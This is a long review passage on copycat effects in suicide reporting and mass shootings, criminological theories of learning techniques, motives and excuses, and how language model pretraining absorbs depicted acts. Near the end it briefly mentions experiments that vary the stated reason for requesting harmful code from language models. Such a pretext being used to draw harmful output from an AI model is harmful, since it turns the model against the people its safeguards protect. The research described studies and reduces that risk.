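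Journalists can also improve quickly. Sorensen, Lien and colleagues (2022), in *The Tool for Evaluating Media Portrayals of Suicide (TEMPOS)*, scored 220 American articles from June 2018, when two celebrities died by suicide three days apart. On average, articles published on the day of the first death followed 62% of the American guidelines, and those published on the day of the second followed 80%. Criticism of the first day's coverage may explain the improvement. The articles most often omitted information about where to find help.

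It is much less clear that following the guidelines prevents deaths. Only three studies, from Austria and Canada, measured suicides. Together they found a suicide rate 3% lower after the guidelines, with an interval from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. The largest fall was in Austria, particularly in regions where journalists worked closely with the people who wrote the guidelines. Sorensen and colleagues cite an 84% fall in suicides after a campaign in Vienna in the 1980s, but the campaign concerned one type of suicide, so the figure does not show that all suicides in the city fell by that much.

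Evidence from high-profile deaths is mixed on whether careful reporting prevents further suicides. After the singer Kurt Cobain died in 1994, local media held back details and repeated prevention messages, and suicides in the Seattle area hardly changed. But suicides rose in Canada and Australia after Robin Williams's death, even though journalists there had improved their reporting. *The Media and Suicide* argues that experts should address the potential benefits of coverage instead of telling journalists how to report suicide.

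Annual suicide rates are also a poor way to test the guidelines. Suppose one celebrity suicide a year raises suicides by 13% for a month. Guidelines that prevented the whole increase would lower the annual total by only about 1%, far too little for the three existing studies to detect. It would be better to score how closely journalists followed the guidelines after many celebrity suicides, then check whether suicides rose less in the weeks after coverage that followed them.

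## Copycat mass attacks: event counts and case studies

Mass killings are too rare for researchers to compare a month's total with a forecast, as they can with suicides. *USA Today* counted 232 in the United States between 2006 and 2013, each with at least four people dead besides the killer, or about one every 12.6 days. Researchers instead check whether the dates cluster more than they would by chance.

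One possible reason for bunching is contagion, a general rise in the risk of further attacks after each one. The Trace (2023), a news site that covers gun violence, distinguishes this from copycatting, in which a particular attacker draws inspiration from an earlier attacker and tries to repeat what he did. A copycat may act years later, so copycatting can occur even if attacks don't bunch together.

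### How a self-exciting model works

A self-exciting model, which seismologists also use for aftershocks, treats the chance of an attack on a given day as the sum of two parts. The first is a background rate, which would exist even if attackers didn't influence each other. The second comes from earlier attacks, each of which raises the chance of another by an amount that soon fades.

expected attacks today = background rate + N × (the share of each earlier attack's effect that falls today, added up over all earlier attacks)

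Here N is the average number of further attacks that each attack directly causes. The researchers use software to find the value of N and the speed of fading that make the actual dates most probable. If the dates would be much less probable with N at zero, they conclude that attacks are contagious.

Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, were the first to apply such a model to mass killings. For the 176 killings in the *USA Today* data that involved firearms, they estimated N at 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.56), with an effect lasting 13 days on average. The 0.30 is a best estimate and the true figure could be lower, although the abstract says "at least 0.30". In this model the effect fades gradually, and more than a third of the further killings come after those 13 days.

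A killing that follows from another can lead to more. If each one causes 0.30 others, the next round adds 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, the one after that 0.027, and so on. The average length of a chain, counting the killing that started it, is

1 + 0.30 + 0.09 + 0.027 + … = 1/(1 − 0.30) ≈ 1.43

So 0.43 of every 1.43 killings (30%, or about 53 of the 176) would not have happened without an earlier one. The average chain has 1.14 killings at the low end of the confidence interval and 2.27 at the high end. The daily change in risk is still small. The expected number of killings rises by about 0.02 on the day after a killing, compared with an average of about 0.06 per day.

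Towers and colleagues also found contagion among 188 school shootings, each of which led to an estimated 0.22 more. They found no significant contagion among shootings in which three or fewer people died, and suggest that these are too common to cause the same sensation. But the estimate for these shootings was 0.28, almost the same as for mass killings, and its interval of 0 to 0.62 is too wide to show whether smaller shootings are less contagious.

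Killings close together in time were not especially close together geographically, which is consistent with national news spreading the effect. But Towers and colleagues did not measure news coverage, and any brief cluster counts as contagion in their model. They adjusted for the day of the week, school terms and slow changes in the background rate, but anything else that raised the risk across the country for a few weeks would still look like contagion.

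### The same dates, a different answer

Lankford and Tomek, in *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, studied the same 232 killings and found no short-term contagion. They compared the clusters in the real dates with those in 500 sets of randomly generated dates, and also compared killings that had received different amounts of public attention. They did not rule out copycat effects over longer periods. *Random Acts of Violence* reached a similar conclusion about 323 mass killings up to October 2016, which seemed to be spread evenly over time.

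*Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings* (Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez, 2018) explained how the same dates could give opposite answers about contagion. Lankford and Tomek had relied mainly on the share of killings that came within 14 days of the previous one. Killings happen every 12 or 13 days on average, so most fall inside that window by chance. The expected share was 69% if the dates were random and 71% under the contagion model, and the actual share was 71%. The two predictions are close because the contagion model predicts more killings than chance in the first few days and fewer after about a week, and these differences nearly cancel out by day 14.

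When the researchers compared the gaps day by day, the contagion model fitted better. It also better predicted the gaps between 102 later killings, from 2014 to October 2017, that were not used to build either model.

The reanalysis shows convincingly that the 14-day count was a weak test, but it is less convincing as new evidence for contagion. The background rate could change over time in the contagion model but not in the random one, which may explain part of the contagion model's better fit. The 2015 paper made a fairer comparison by letting the background rate change in both models, and its results also favoured contagion.

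### What counts as a mass shooting

Boyd and Molyneux (2021), in *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, dropped the assumption that the effect fades along a smooth curve. ("Hawkes process" is another name for a self-exciting model.) Their software gives each shooting a probability of belonging to the background and a probability of having followed from each earlier shooting. It uses those probabilities to estimate the background rate and the timing of the effect, then uses the estimates to revise the probabilities, and repeats this until they settle. The results for four American lists differed greatly:

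| List | What it counts | Shootings | Further shootings caused by each | Share of those within two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brady Campaign, 2005–2013 | Three or more people shot | 477 | 0.90 | 23% |
| Stanford, 1999–2016 | Three or more people shot | 262 | 0.72 | 60% |
| Gun Violence Archive, 2012–2020 | Four or more people shot, including gang violence | 2,669 | 0.66 | 90% |
| *Mother Jones*, 1999–2020 | Three or more people killed, mostly in public rampages | 92 | 0.46 | 2% |

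By the sum above, an N of 0.90 means that the average chain has ten shootings and that nine in ten shootings follow from an earlier one, which is hard to believe. The estimate is probably this high because the model keeps the background rate constant, so any increase in shootings over the years, whatever its cause, is counted as contagion. Boyd and Molyneux acknowledge that a constant rate may be too simple for the *Mother Jones* list, in which 40% of the shootings happened in the last five years.

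They also describe 0.90 as almost three times what Towers and colleagues found in the same Brady data, but that earlier figure, 0.30, came from the *USA Today* killings.

The lists differ too much for one answer to apply to all of them. The Gun Violence Archive recorded about six shootings a week, so nearly every shooting has several others just before it, and any two weeks with many shootings can look like contagion. On the *Mother Jones* list, the estimate implies that about one shooting over 21 years resulted from another in the previous two weeks. With so little data, a modest short-term effect would be easy to miss.

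Some researchers think the lists should not mix such different crimes. Many mass killings happen within a family at home and get little national coverage, so not many strangers could learn of them. James Alan Fox, a criminologist at Northeastern University, therefore separated public mass shootings from the rest.

### Does coverage lead to shootings?

In a 2021 study described by The Trace, Fox and four co-authors counted stories in more than a dozen newspapers, on several television news programmes and from the Associated Press. Coverage jumped after public mass shootings, especially in the first three days, but the jumps did not predict more shootings. The study is limited because it covers only public mass shootings, and there are few of them.

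Jetter and Walker (2022), in *News coverage and mass shootings in the US*, reached the opposite conclusion. They needed something that changed the amount of coverage without otherwise changing the risk of a shooting, and they chose natural disasters. When many people die in an earthquake abroad, the evening news has less time for shootings at home. They counted segments on a single programme, *ABC World News Tonight*, and found fewer shootings after disasters had displaced the coverage. The effect of coverage lasted 4 to 10 days in an earlier version of the paper and up to a month in the published version.

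This is better evidence that coverage causes shootings than clustered dates are, provided that disasters affect shootings only by displacing news about them. A disaster might also change the public mood or what else people watch. Jetter and Walker found that the overall number of murders did not follow shooting news, so coverage did not seem to encourage every kind of killing. They also found that mass shootings were more likely after anniversaries of the deadliest ones. Later shootings can't affect the date of an anniversary, which rules out reverse causation, but some attackers may choose a date near the anniversary for an attack they would have carried out anyway.

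A third study of coverage has a basic flaw. Lin, Fei and colleagues (2018), in *What have we learned from the time trend of mass shootings*, found that the more online articles appeared per day after a shooting, the sooner the next shooting came, with a correlation of −0.70. But they calculated articles per day by dividing the number of articles by the number of days until the next shooting. If every shooting produced 100 articles, a gap of 10 days would give 10 articles a day and a gap of 100 days would give one. The correlation would be strongly negative even if coverage had no effect on when the next shooting happened.

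If media coverage causes one mass shooting to lead to others, the most heavily covered shootings should lead to the most. Fox, Gerdes and colleagues (2021), in *The Newsworthiness of Mass Public Shootings*, found that shootings with many casualties got substantially more coverage. But in Boyd and Molyneux's three largest lists, the shootings with the most victims were estimated to lead to the fewest others. This is the opposite of what the coverage theory predicts, though the estimates are very uncertain.

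Newer studies have not settled the dispute. *Temporal analysis of the clustering and hypothesized social contagion* (Hornberger, King and Jacobson, 2025) found no prominent contagion among public mass killings but some evidence of a subtle effect, according to *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States* (Diouane and Silver, 2026). Diouane and Silver studied 200 public shootings from 1966 to 2024 to test whether an attacker's death or survival influences how later attacks end. They estimate that each attack whose perpetrator survived led, on average, to 0.34 attacks in which the perpetrator died at the scene (interval 0.09 to 0.81). They suggest that trials keep surviving attackers in the news for longer.

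Their model allows only values between 0 and 1, all equally likely at the start. Its intervals can't include zero, so the fact that this one doesn't is weak evidence of an effect.

### Attackers who studied earlier attackers

The evidence that some attackers followed the example of earlier ones is much stronger, because the later attackers said so. SchoolShooters.info's *Role Models, Contagions, and Copycats* reports that many school shooters had studied earlier attacks and the attackers' writings. *Mass Shootings and the Copycat Effect* (2025) identified 21 copycat cases in nine countries outside the United States between 1999 and 2022.

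In a 2024 study by Adam Lankford and Jason Silva, which Diouane and Silver summarise, nearly 80% of copycats attacked more than a year after their role model, and the average gap was about eight years. A model that tests for a rise in risk over two weeks would miss almost all of them, so Lankford and Tomek's null result is compatible with Lankford's later work on copycats. As the psychologist Changiz Mohiyeddini points out, researchers use counts over time to test whether the rate of attacks rises, and case studies to test whether one person influenced another.

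Lankford and Silva also found that copycats resembled their role models. According to ZME Science, many attacked at the same age, 59% attacked in the same country, and they were nearly three times as likely to choose similar places, such as schools. Some of this resemblance would exist without any influence. The 21 copycats outside the United States were all men under 34, and most attacked in schools, so any two of them would have a lot in common.

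*Different Types of Role Model Influence and Fame Seeking Among Mass Killers* examines the clearest cases, in which attackers themselves acknowledged a role model's influence. Most felt drawn to their role models as people and had not learned from them how to carry out an attack. In Bandura's terms, this looks more like an effect on motivation than acquisition of a technique.

### Withholding attackers' names

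Some attackers want to be famous. In *The globalization of American mass shootings*, Silva and Lankford (2024) found many similarities between fame-seeking attackers in the United States and those in other countries. Campaigns such as No Notoriety and Don't Name Them ask journalists to leave out attackers' names and pictures, so that an attack no longer brings fame and later attackers have nobody to identify with. Silva told PsyPost that his findings support such efforts, because copycats seem to depend almost entirely on news coverage and social media to learn about their role models.

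Route Fifty (2017) argues that the public is unlikely to accept complete anonymity for attackers, because people want to know who carried out an attack and why. It mentions a milder proposal from *Mother Jones* to use the attacker's name less, limit portraits and ban photographs that might glorify the attacker. These proposals resemble the guidelines on suicide reporting.

None of the studies described here compared attacks before and after newsrooms adopted a policy of withholding attackers' names. Jetter and Walker come closest, but they studied the effect of less coverage, and a report that omits the name can be just as long. The case for withholding names therefore rests on what attackers have said about their motives and on the plausible idea that attackers would care whether they were named.

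A direct test would be difficult. Diouane and Silver's data include 123 public mass shootings from 2000 to September 2024, or about five a year. If a no-name policy prevented one in ten, there would be about 45 shootings over a decade instead of 50, and chance alone often moves a count of that size by seven. The long delay adds to the difficulty, since people who read about earlier attackers before the policy began could still act on what they read many years later. Researchers might learn more, and sooner, by checking whether people at risk search for or write about attackers less when reports leave out the name.

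### Why resemblance is weak evidence

Mohiyeddini (2026) argues in *When severe violence becomes a script* that people are far too quick to conclude that one crime influenced another because the two are similar. The paper is about a crime even rarer than mass attacks, the killing of children by mothers with psychosis, but its main argument applies more widely.

Someone who already has violent ideas of a particular kind may follow news about a similar crime because of them, just as aggressive children may choose violent programmes. The same ideas may later lead to a similar act. An investigator would then find that the person followed the story closely and did something like it, even if the story made no difference. So a close match between the two acts isn't enough to show that the story influenced the person.

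Mohiyeddini proposes checking whether a person's messages changed after they read a story. If an unusual detail from the story is absent from their messages before they read it, appears in them afterwards and is then repeated in the act, the story probably supplied it. A story may also strengthen an idea the person already had, in which case records should show more searching, rehearsal or planning after exposure. As a further check, investigators should compare the act with other well-known crimes of the same period. If it resembles those just as much, its resemblance to the story is weak evidence of influence.

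A murder trial in Texas shows what can happen without such rules. In 2002 the prosecution's expert witness testified that a television drama had shown a crime like the defendant's shortly before she committed it, and the prosecution suggested that she had copied the episode. The jury convicted her, but no such episode existed. An appeal court reversed the conviction in 2005, and a second jury found her not guilty by reason of insanity.

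These rules would disqualify much of the evidence about copycat mass attacks. An attacker's praise for an earlier attacker shows that he knew of him and identified with him, but not that he would have acted differently if he hadn't. However, the rules require good records from before the person encountered the story, which seldom exist, and a lack of records doesn't show a lack of influence. Nobody has tested Mohiyeddini's model, and there is not yet a way to score how closely two crimes match. Mohiyeddini also says that extending the model to mass shootings would require a new account of who is vulnerable, since a grievance is not an illness.

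The model's other main claim is that stories mostly shape how a violent act happens and seldom supply the motive, which is consistent with Ray Surette's research on offenders. The attackers who admired their role models but learned no methods from them are hard to reconcile with this claim. They may have intended violence before they found anyone to admire, but only records from before then could show this.

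## Learning techniques and learning excuses: studies of offenders

Some mass attackers admired an earlier attacker but learned no methods from him. By the 1940s, criminologists studying ordinary thieves and delinquent boys had already separated these two kinds of influence. Edwin Sutherland, a sociologist at Indiana University, completed his theory of differential association in 1947. He held that people learn crime from other people, chiefly family and close friends, in the same way they learn anything else.

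KPU's *Learning Theories*, a chapter in a Canadian open textbook, sets out Sutherland's nine propositions. The fourth is that offenders learn both techniques, which may be as simple as grabbing a bag or as complicated as forging a cheque, and motives, drives, rationalizations and attitudes.

Sutherland called people's views about whether to obey a law "definitions". "Shops can afford it" is a definition favourable to shoplifting, and "stealing is stealing" is an unfavourable one. He thought people turn to crime when the favourable definitions they have met outweigh the unfavourable ones. Definitions count for more if they come often, over a long period, early in life or from someone the person looks up to. He added that wanting money can't explain theft by itself, because people who work for wages want it too.

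Researchers cannot count all the definitions a person has encountered, so they usually ask about friends' offending and the person's own attitudes instead.

Sutherland gave the media little weight compared with people met face to face. According to *Copycat Crime and Copycat Criminals* (Surette, 2022), the criminologist Daniel Glaser brought the media back into the theory in 1956. Glaser argued that people can take their view of crime from anyone they identify with, including people they have never met and fictional characters.

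### Burgess and Akers add reinforcement

Sutherland never specified how the learning works. The psychologist B. F. Skinner, who studied how rewards and punishments shape behaviour, taught at the same university in the late 1940s, but Sutherland did not use his ideas, as Open Oregon's *Learning Theories* points out. In 1966 Robert Burgess and Ronald Akers rewrote differential association in Skinner's terms, and Akers developed the result into a theory with four parts.

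Differential association now means the company a person keeps, and definitions are still attitudes towards breaking the law. Differential reinforcement is the balance of rewards and punishments that follow an act or that the person expects. Imitation is copying what others do, and Akers thought it mattered most for the first attempt. Suppose a boy sees his friends steal from a shop, hears them say that nobody gets hurt, and copies them once. He is likely to steal again if they admire him for it and he gets to keep the goods, but he may not if he is caught. His friends' remark works as a cue that stealing will be rewarded. Behaviour analysts explain the effect of seeing someone else rewarded in much the same way.

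Critics have complained that the theory is circular. A reinforcer is by definition something that makes an act more frequent, so "he kept stealing because something reinforced it" can't be false. The complaint no longer applies if researchers measure the rewards separately, for example by asking teenagers how their friends would react to a theft and then checking who steals.

### Which parts predict offending

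Travis Pratt and colleagues (2010) combined well over a hundred studies, published between 1974 and 2003, that tested parts of Akers's theory. The company people kept and their attitudes predicted offending best, with average correlations of a little over 0.2. The averages for reinforcement and imitation were only about 0.1. If a group is split into two equal halves, a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to offending rates of 60% in one half and 40% in the other, and a correlation of 0.1 corresponds to 55% and 45%.

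Surveys measure imitation poorly, so this finding is only weak evidence against it. Someone with many delinquent friends has also seen many delinquent acts, so the effect of watching those acts may appear in a statistical model as an effect of having delinquent friends. If Akers was right that imitation mainly leads people to begin offending, surveys of people who already offend will also miss much of its effect.

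The estimates for friends and attitudes also have weaknesses. They varied a good deal with each study's measures and controls. Pratt and colleagues used only published studies, though they argued that this caused little bias. Many of the studies were about teenage drinking, smoking or marijuana use. A friend who smokes can supply cigarettes as well as set an example, so friends may influence robbery differently.

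### Do offenders choose offending friends?

The main objection to the theory is that people's behaviour may correlate with their friends' behaviour without being caused by it. In *A General Theory of Crime* (1990), Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi argued that people with little self-control get into trouble and also end up in each other's company.

Many studies also ask teenagers to report their friends' offences, and teenagers who steal may assume that their friends steal too. *The Co-development of Friends' Delinquency with Adolescents' Delinquency and Short-term Mindsets* describes a partial remedy, which is to ask about offences teenagers committed with their friends, since they don't have to guess about offences they took part in. But such an offence counts as both the friend's behaviour and the teenager's own, so it can't show who led whom.

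Better evidence comes from surveys of whole school classes, in which every pupil names their friends and reports their own offences several times. The researchers run a computer simulation of what happened between surveys. At each small step, one simulated pupil may make or drop a friend, or offend a little more or less. The researchers adjust the pupils' preferences until the simulated classes resemble the real ones. There is evidence of selection if the simulation fits only when pupils prefer friends who offend about as much as they do, and of influence if it fits only when pupils shift towards their existing friends' level of offending. *The Short-Term Dynamics of Peers and Delinquent Behavior* explains that the models also allow for ordinary habits of friendship, such as returning a friendship or preferring friends of the same sex.

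*Selection and Influence* (Gallupe, McLevey and Brown, 2019) combines the studies that used this method. On average, young people chose friends who offended about as much as they did, and they also became more like their friends. Influence varied with the type of behaviour, the country and the year the study began. Gallupe and colleagues found nothing that made selection reliably stronger or weaker.

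The objection is partly right, because some of the correlation with friends' offending comes from selection. Treating all of it as learning exaggerates how much people learn from their friends. The simulations also can't account for every circumstance that friends share. If two friends both start skipping school because a strict teacher has left, it will look as though one influenced the other.

Inmates don't choose their company, which makes institutions a useful place to test how companions affect later crime. Patrick Bayer, Randi Hjalmarsson and David Pozen (2009) followed more than 8,000 young offenders released from 169 institutions in Florida. They compared people who had been in the same institution at different times and so had different companions. Time spent with more burglars made a return to burglary more likely, and the same was true of several other offences, including petty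 theft and drug crimes. The effect appeared mainly among those who had committed that kind of crime before. Inmates could have been picking up better methods or useful contacts for crimes they were already willing to commit, though companions might also have strengthened an existing wish to commit them.

### What prisoners say they took from the media

Ray Surette, a criminologist at the University of Central Florida, has spent much of his career asking offenders whether they copied crimes from the media. In his largest such survey, 574 inmates of an Orlando jail answered anonymously. The university's *Study Media Instructs but Doesn't Cause Criminal Behavior* reports that most of them had long arrest records and a quarter were women.

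Of these inmates, 28% had considered a copycat crime and 22% had attempted one. Men (26%) were more likely than women (10%) to have attempted one. Half of the attempts came before age 18, and most were unplanned and carried out alone. Only a fifth were violent, so about 4% of the inmates had attempted a violent copycat crime.

Other surveys of offenders give similar totals. Surette had earlier surveyed 68 boys in the same county who were held as adults for serious offences, and about a quarter had tried to copy a crime. Surette's *Estimating The Prevalence Of Copycat Crime* combines ten estimates from fifty years, with just under 1,500 respondents, and also finds a rate of about one in four, though the results varied considerably between studies. The rate is lower outside prison. In *Copycat crime among non-incarcerated adults* (2020), about one in 20 of 601 adults had attempted a copycat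 crime and one in ten had considered it. These adults were interviewed face to face, which may explain some of the gap, because people admit more on an anonymous form.

Surette wanted to know whether the media act as a trigger, making people commit crimes they otherwise wouldn't, or as a rudder, steering people who would offend anyway. He asked the inmates how many of their friends and relatives had stolen, robbed, burgled or hurt someone in a fight. Inmates who knew more offenders were more likely to have copied a crime from the media, and knowing offenders combined with an interest in crime stories was an especially strong predictor. The strongest predictor was finding the media helpful for information about crime, and about 19% of the inmates found them highly helpful.

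According to Mohiyeddini, Surette concluded that offenders take instructions from the media more than motivations. Mohiyeddini adds that Surette finds copying more common in theft and other crimes for gain, where a method is useful, than in violence that expresses anger.

The conclusion is plausible, but the survey supports it less firmly than the rudder image suggests. Everyone who answered was in jail, so without law-abiding viewers for comparison, the survey can't show whether the media helped turn anyone into an offender. An inmate who copied a burglary from a film will naturally call films helpful, so the strongest predictor nearly restates the outcome. Some answers also sound more like motivation than instruction. About one in six inmates had looked for a fight after watching something, and about one in four had wanted a gun after a film, a programme or a song.

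Self-reports probably also favour instructions because people can more easily remember where they learned them. A man can remember which film showed him how to start a car without a key, but he is much less likely to know where he got the idea that stealing cars was exciting, since that kind of influence may build up over years from many sources.

Surette counts a crime as a copycat crime if, without the media, it would not have happened or would have taken a different form. The "one in four" figure therefore includes both people who would never have offended and people who would have offended in another way.

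Studies of individual cases have a similar problem. *How fictional violence shapes the actions of copycat offenders* (Petrova, 2026) describes a small study in which offenders inspired by films, television or games often used a character's specific methods. But a distinctive method also makes copying easier to recognise, so offenders who took only a motive from a story are less likely to be in such a sample. Journalists also label too many crimes as copycat. In *Journalists do a poor job of correctly identifying copycat crime*, Surette (2015) applied a new measure to a sample of supposed copycat crimes, and fewer than 40% qualified. His criteria include whether the offender saw the story first, whether specific scenes match and what the offender said about it.

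### Excuses

Sutherland grouped rationalizations with motives, but a motive gives someone a reason to want to do something, while a rationalization, or excuse, removes an objection to doing it.

In 1957, Gresham Sykes and David Matza proposed a theory of delinquency centred on excuses. They argued that delinquents accept the rules they break, whereas other sociologists thought delinquents had rejected respectable values for their own. They pointed out that many delinquents feel guilty, admire honest people and have firm views about whom one may not rob. Delinquents therefore need some way to quiet their conscience before breaking the rules. Sykes and Matza called this neutralization and described five techniques for it, which they regarded as a large part of what Sutherland had meant by definitions favourable to crime.

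Bandura later described eight mechanisms of moral disengagement, his name for the ways people switch off self-condemnation. He was interested in soldiers, executives and terrorists as well as delinquents. The two lists overlap heavily:

| Example | Sykes and Matza's technique | Bandura's mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| "My boss told me to do it." | Denial of responsibility | Displacement of responsibility |
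| "We all did a bit of it." | Denial of responsibility, in part | Diffusion of responsibility |
| "They're insured, so nobody lost anything." | Denial of injury | Disregard or distortion of consequences |
| "We only borrowed the car." | Denial of injury | Euphemistic labelling |
| "He had it coming." | Denial of the victim | Attribution of blame |
| "People like that are animals." | Denial of the victim, in part | Dehumanization |
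| "I couldn't let my friends down." | Appeal to higher loyalties | Moral justification |
| "The police are bigger crooks than I am." | Condemnation of the condemners | Advantageous comparison, in part |
| "At least I didn't hurt anyone, like he did." | No close equivalent | Advantageous comparison |

Condemnation of the condemners fits worst, because it doesn't have to compare the two sides' conduct. It attacks whoever objects, as when someone calls a judge biased.

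People who accept such excuses tend to be more aggressive. Gianluca Gini, Tiziana Pozzoli and Shelley Hymel (2014) combined 27 samples totaling 17,776 children and adolescents and found an average correlation of 0.28 between moral disengagement and aggression (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.32), which accounts for about 8% of the variation. The correlation is several times the long-term effect of violent games, but this comparison exaggerates the difference because the figures for games come from studies that controlled for earlier aggression. The correlation was larger when the same source supplied both measures, such as a child who filled in both questionnaires, and larger among adolescents than among children. It was about the same for different types of aggression.

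### Before the act or after it

A bully who agrees that some children deserve rough treatment may have held that view before he hit anyone, or he may have adopted it afterwards to feel better. Either order would produce the same correlation between the belief and bullying, but an excuse counts as neutralization only if it was available before the act.

Donald Cressey, a student of Sutherland's, interviewed imprisoned embezzlers for *Other People's Money* (1953) to try to establish whether their excuses came before or after the theft. The embezzlers were bookkeepers, bank staff and others whom an employer had trusted with money. They already knew how to take it, because stealing it required much the same skills as their jobs. Cressey found that they stole when they had a money problem they felt unable to tell anyone about and had found a way to describe the theft that fitted their picture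 of themselves as honest. Often they told themselves they were borrowing. Cressey insisted that the excuse came before the theft, but he was relying on the memories of convicted men who had spent months or years thinking about how to explain themselves.

Following people over time avoids that problem. Robert Agnew (1994) used the National Youth Survey, which tracked American teenagers from year to year. Few approved of violence in general, but many accepted at least one excuse for it. Those who accepted more excuses tended to be more violent a year later. The link was strongest among teenagers who disapproved of violence and had delinquent friends. Sykes and Matza would predict this, since someone who approves of violence doesn't need an excuse for it.

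An experiment can go further by supplying the excuse. Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson (1975) had students supervise a group of decision-makers and punish bad decisions with what they believed were electric shocks, choosing the strength each time. Before they began, some students overheard an assistant call the group perceptive and understanding, some heard him call them a rotten, animalistic lot, and others heard no description. The students chose the strongest shocks for the people he had insulted and the weakest for those he had praised. His brief remarks affected the punishment even though they contained no information about how to hurt anyone. However, they only changed the strength of the shocks, because the students' role already required them to give some.

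People also make excuses after the act. In a 1958 study by Judson Mills, schoolchildren answered a questionnaire about their views on cheating, then entered a contest in which they could cheat. Afterwards, those who had cheated were more lenient about it than before, and those who had resisted were stricter. Because their views changed after the first questionnaire, earlier leniency can't fully explain the difference between the two groups, even though the children chose for themselves whether to cheat.

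So an excuse can come before an offence or after it, and an excuse made after one offence can make the next easier. Someone who steals on impulse, for example, may find an excuse afterwards and have it ready the next time. Criminologists call this hardening. Because of it, experienced offenders will report plenty of excuses on a questionnaire. The best time to look for neutralization is before a first offence, but few studies have done this.

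### Technique, motive and excuse

A text about crime can thus convey a technique, a motive or an excuse. Censors recognised something like this long before psychologists tested it. Under the Hays Code, a set of rules that Hollywood adopted in the 1930s, film-makers agreed not to show in detail how to crack a safe or dynamite a train (technique), or to present crime in a way that might "inspire others with a desire for imitation" (motive). They also accepted that "Revenge in modern times shall not be justified" (excuse).

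There is some evidence that people can learn techniques, motives and excuses separately. The children in Bandura's 1965 experiment had learned a technique that many of them didn't use until someone offered them a sticker. Cressey's embezzlers had learned their techniques at work, for honest purposes. Some mass attackers took inspiration from a role model but no methods. The students who heard an insult got only an excuse for giving stronger shocks. In Bandura's scheme of attention, retention, reproduction and motivation, the technique is what an observer retains and reproduces, while motives and excuses both belong to motivation. Distinguishing motives from excuses matters in practice because a story can make a crime look unattractive and still suggest that the victim deserved it.

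The distinction remains partly an inference, since each of these studies looked at one component and none measured all three in the same people. Real stories tend to combine them. A film about a likeable bank robber may show how he got into the vault, how well he lived afterwards and how badly the bank had treated his family. Researchers could separate the components by writing several versions of one story, each missing one component, and giving them to different readers. They would then have to test what the readers knew, wanted and were prepared to excuse. Such comparisons are much easier with language models, and some experimenters have already kept harmful code the same while changing the stated reason for requesting it.

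## How learning to predict text differs from watching a person

People can learn how an act is done without ever doing it, because watching and doing are different activities. In ordinary language model training, learning to predict an act in text also trains the model to write it. The model writes by sampling words from the same kind of predictions that training improves, so a change to the weights that helps it predict a burglary in a story also makes it more likely to write that burglary after the same opening. However, writing a burglary into a story is very different from misbehaving in a conversation when nobody asked for it.

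### The loss on an act and on its outcome

Suppose a story begins with a clerk whose accounts don't balance on the night before an audit. She falsifies them, and later her employer either promotes or dismisses her. The loss has one part for the act and one for the outcome:

loss = −ln p(act | context) − ln p(outcome | context, act)

The vertical bar means "given", so the second part depends on how predictable the outcome was once the story had reached the act. An act usually takes several tokens, but their losses simply add up. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 have a combined probability of 0.1 and a combined loss of 0.69 + 0.92 + 0.69 = 2.30. With invented probabilities for the two endings, the sums look like this:

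| Ending | p(act) | Loss on the act | p(outcome) | Loss on the outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 3.91 |
| Dismissal | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 2.81 |

The totals differ only because dismissal was the more predictable ending. The loss on the act is 2.30 in both stories, and raising the act's probability from 0.1 to 0.2 would lower that loss by 0.69 in both. The later punishment does not weaken this direct pressure to predict the act. In Bandura's 1965 experiment, by contrast, children copied less when the film ended with a scolding.

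If the clerk falsifies the accounts in 10 of 100 stories with the same opening, the forecast with the lowest average loss is 10%, whether all ten clerks go to prison or all ten become rich. Adding stories with that opening in which the clerk does something else lowers that forecast.

Rewards and punishments affect a learner directly when the learner itself receives them. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a mathematical model in which copies of an AI agent choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct, and only those that choose the rewarded action reproduce. If the environment rewards the task 80% of the time and the rule 20%, the population grows fastest in the long run when 80% of the copies choose the task. These agents match how often an action is rewarded, whereas a text predictor matches how often characters do it. Reinforcement learning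 in post-training is closer to how these agents learn, though Brennan and colleagues tested their theory only on small networks, not on language models.

### How an outcome or a warning can still matter

The two-part sum leaves out that a network uses the same weights at every position. The network also computes an internal state for each token and uses those states to predict later tokens. Adjusting the weights to better predict the clerk's dismissal can therefore also change how the network represents the fraud.

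Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much the influence of later losses on earlier states matters by blocking it during training. They first used an artificial task that rewards preparation, where always answering zero gives an error of 1.26. Normally trained networks had errors of at most 0.096, while networks trained with the influence blocked had errors between 0.97 and 1.26. On ordinary text, blocking made little difference to a small network, GPT-2, because the features that helped predict the next word mostly helped predict later words too. The effect was larger in a network with 2.8 billion weights.

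A large network may thus come to represent fraud as something that gets people fired. That could affect what the Assistant does later, but it need not make the network predict fraud less often. If fraud is still as common in stories, predicting it less often would make the network less accurate.

A warning can have a more direct effect if it comes before the act. Suppose each of the ten stories about fraud opens with a sentence condemning it, and none of the other 90 does. The best forecast of fraud is then 100% after that sentence and 0% without it. If the sentence comes at the end instead, the forecast at the moment of the act stays at 10%, because the network has not yet processed the warning.

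Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, scored the sentences in 3.3 billion tokens of text for toxicity and put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" before each one. They then trained a small network on all of it, including the toxic sentences. When they prompted the network with the "good" marker, the text it wrote had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for text from a network trained without markers.

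A cue can work without mentioning harm. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes training a network on text preceded by the address of its source website. The network's output was less toxic when the prompt began with Wikipedia's address. The address also reduced toxicity, though by less, in a network trained without such labels, presumably because ordinary web pages contain addresses too. Maini and colleagues combined several kinds of cue. They used disclaimers to introduce sensitive ideas in their rewritten text, and they scattered a special warning tag through text they had classed as unsafe. While the network was writing, their software discarded the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to that tag.

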